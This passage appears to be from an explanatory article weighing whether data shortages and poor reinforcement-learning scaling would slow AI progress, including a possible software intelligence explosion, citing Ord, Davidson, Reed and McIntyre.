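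Ord's view of what happens at human level is closer to the forecast, but only for pretraining. He expects models that learn from human writing to slow down near the top of the human range, once they have no better techniques to copy. He compares them to a country that has caught up with the richest economies and can no longer grow by importing their methods. He thinks reinforcement learning can take a program past human level "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did in Go. He expects the lack of information to narrow the range of what models learn instead. Pretraining taught models thousands of things that nobody had planned, such as Ming dynasty politics, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches what the developer chose to train them on.

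Inefficiency alone would not make progress slow down. If reinforcement learning always took 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, progress would take more compute from the start, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain, so b in Barak's formula would stay the same. It would fall only if the model learned less from each unit of compute as training went on. That could happen as tasks get longer, because an attempt of a million tokens still ends in a single pass or fail.

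There is some evidence that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on extra compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare extra training with letting a model generate longer reasoning. A 100-fold increase in reasoning gave the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers could manage such large increases in training while they used little compute for reinforcement learning, but he expects them to become impractical soon. If he is right, compute would limit reinforcement learning even with an endless supply of good tasks. However, his estimate relies on one company's models, and better methods could change it. Ord also worries about the price of long reasoning, but Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast.

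### Would a shortage of data stop AI from speeding up its own progress?

If AI systems took over AI research, they might improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Davidson calls this a *software intelligence explosion* and, in his report for Forethought, examines whether a lack of data would prevent it.

He thinks a lack of data could delay the start of that stage. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of good research judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. If practice on one kind of task continues to do little for performance on others, developers may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research.

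Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to still matter once AI matches human researchers, because better software will let models reach the same skill with less data, and researchers can use the same data for every experiment. But he expects two other problems to slow progress.

One limit is the quality of the best human work. Until models reach it, developers can still buy better examples from experts, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Beyond that level, there are no better human examples to collect, so an AI would have to think for a long time, using scarce compute, to produce each one. Davidson is confident that this can work because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already build environments for tasks they can't do themselves.

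The other problem, which he calls the "paradigm tax", is the extra work of learning techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. An AI that invented a replacement would have no such material to learn from. A person could learn the new design from a write-up, but current models need far more examples, so the AI would first have to write a large and varied collection of them. Until then, it might be worse than people at working with its own invention.

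Davidson argues that these problems would lengthen every step of progress by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would normally take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortage of data, those steps might take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if the shortage more than doubled the total time.

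The conclusion holds in his example even if the handicap grows a good deal, because he assumed a very rapid acceleration to begin with. The second step would have to take six times as long as normal to match the first. But if the steps would normally take 4 and 3.5 months, and the shortage lengthened the first by half and the second by 80 per cent, they would take 6 and 6.3 months, and progress would no longer speed up. The handicap could well grow this way if checking gets harder as the work moves further beyond what people can judge.

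Davidson also says that in many areas, developers have already been using data close to the best human quality. If progress there hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the ceiling probably matters little. METR's coding results fit that view, but developers increased compute and reinforcement learning at the same time, which could have hidden a slowdown.

He thinks the difficulty of improving data is more likely to jump once than to rise gradually on the way to the ceiling, since collecting what experts know is a different activity from creating something better. If it does rise gradually, past progress has already absorbed part of the slowdown, and improving data might even get easier after the ceiling.

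### What experts know but haven't written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the need for data would slow such an explosion because AI must first master research. Research takes many skills that people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people use without having put it into words, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet. AI can't learn these parts from existing records, even if it becomes a more efficient learner.

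People could create these records. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would gain 300 years' worth of experience of that job in four months. Reed considers a similar plan for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, in which every employee wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that just getting started would take months of recording, that the first round would fail, and that developers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Together, such delays could add several years.

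Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist *prompt injection*, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads. These tasks have to come from people skilled at attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop". McIntyre sells this expertise, so he benefits if it is scarce, and the founder who spoke to Barber and Denain said experts are not hard to find. Both may be right, because the supply of experts depends on the task, and far more people can file an expense report than can break into a leading model.

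Companies may also refuse to share records of their work, since these often contain knowledge that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them, or if they are paid enough. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

Reed and Davidson disagree mainly about what kind of AI will learn from the recordings. Recordings of people at work are too unstructured for current methods, according to Transformer. Davidson assumes that by then AI will have found a method that learns from messy experience as people do, in which case 300 years of experience would be ample. Without such a method, every field would need its own experts, tasks and graders, and collecting the data would take about as long as Reed expects.

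### Can AI find a better way to learn by practising on synthetic tasks?

The dispute therefore depends on whether AI can use mostly synthetic tasks inside a data centre, with only a little experience of the outside world, to develop a learning method that needs about as little data as a person does.

Davidson separates what a network has learned from the way it learns. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. The Transformer was designed for language but also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use the same ability to learn string theory. AI companies could aim for this kind of transfer deliberately by developing a method on coding and mathematics, testing whether it can also teach a model to use accounting software or play a complicated computer game from little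 data, and keeping only what carries over.

Unlike these examples, some learning methods have not transferred well. Beren points out that several techniques that worked in earlier reinforcement learning, including AlphaZero-style tree search and training on stored experience from older versions of a program, do worse than simpler methods on language models. AlphaZero also moved only between games with exact rules and a clear winner. Driving lacks such rules, and Transformer cites research by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on why self-driving cars took decades while AlphaZero took hours. Each round of improvement to the cars had to wait for safe trials on real roads.

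AI could also struggle to find the efficient method because it would have to do the research with the inefficient one. A reader of Davidson's report objected that good research judgement requires learning quickly from few examples as a field advances, so AI might need human-like sample efficiency before it could speed up research on its own. Davidson replies to a similar objection that people would keep doing the parts of the work for which there is little data. Without people, AI could compensate by checking constantly and thinking for very long, which would take considerable compute.

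Past progress offers little guidance, since Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and Davidson finds it unclear how much it has. Davidson is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever match people's sample efficiency, and puts more hope in models that learn while they work, from what they have just read and done. Human learning shows that this is possible, but doesn't show that AI could work out how to do it within months.

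A method like that would help with prose more than with code, which is already easy to check. A junior editor can learn a magazine's taste from a few months of marked-up drafts. A model that learned as efficiently could do the same from records that many editors already keep, so its developer wouldn't need thousands of paid judgements for every style of writing.
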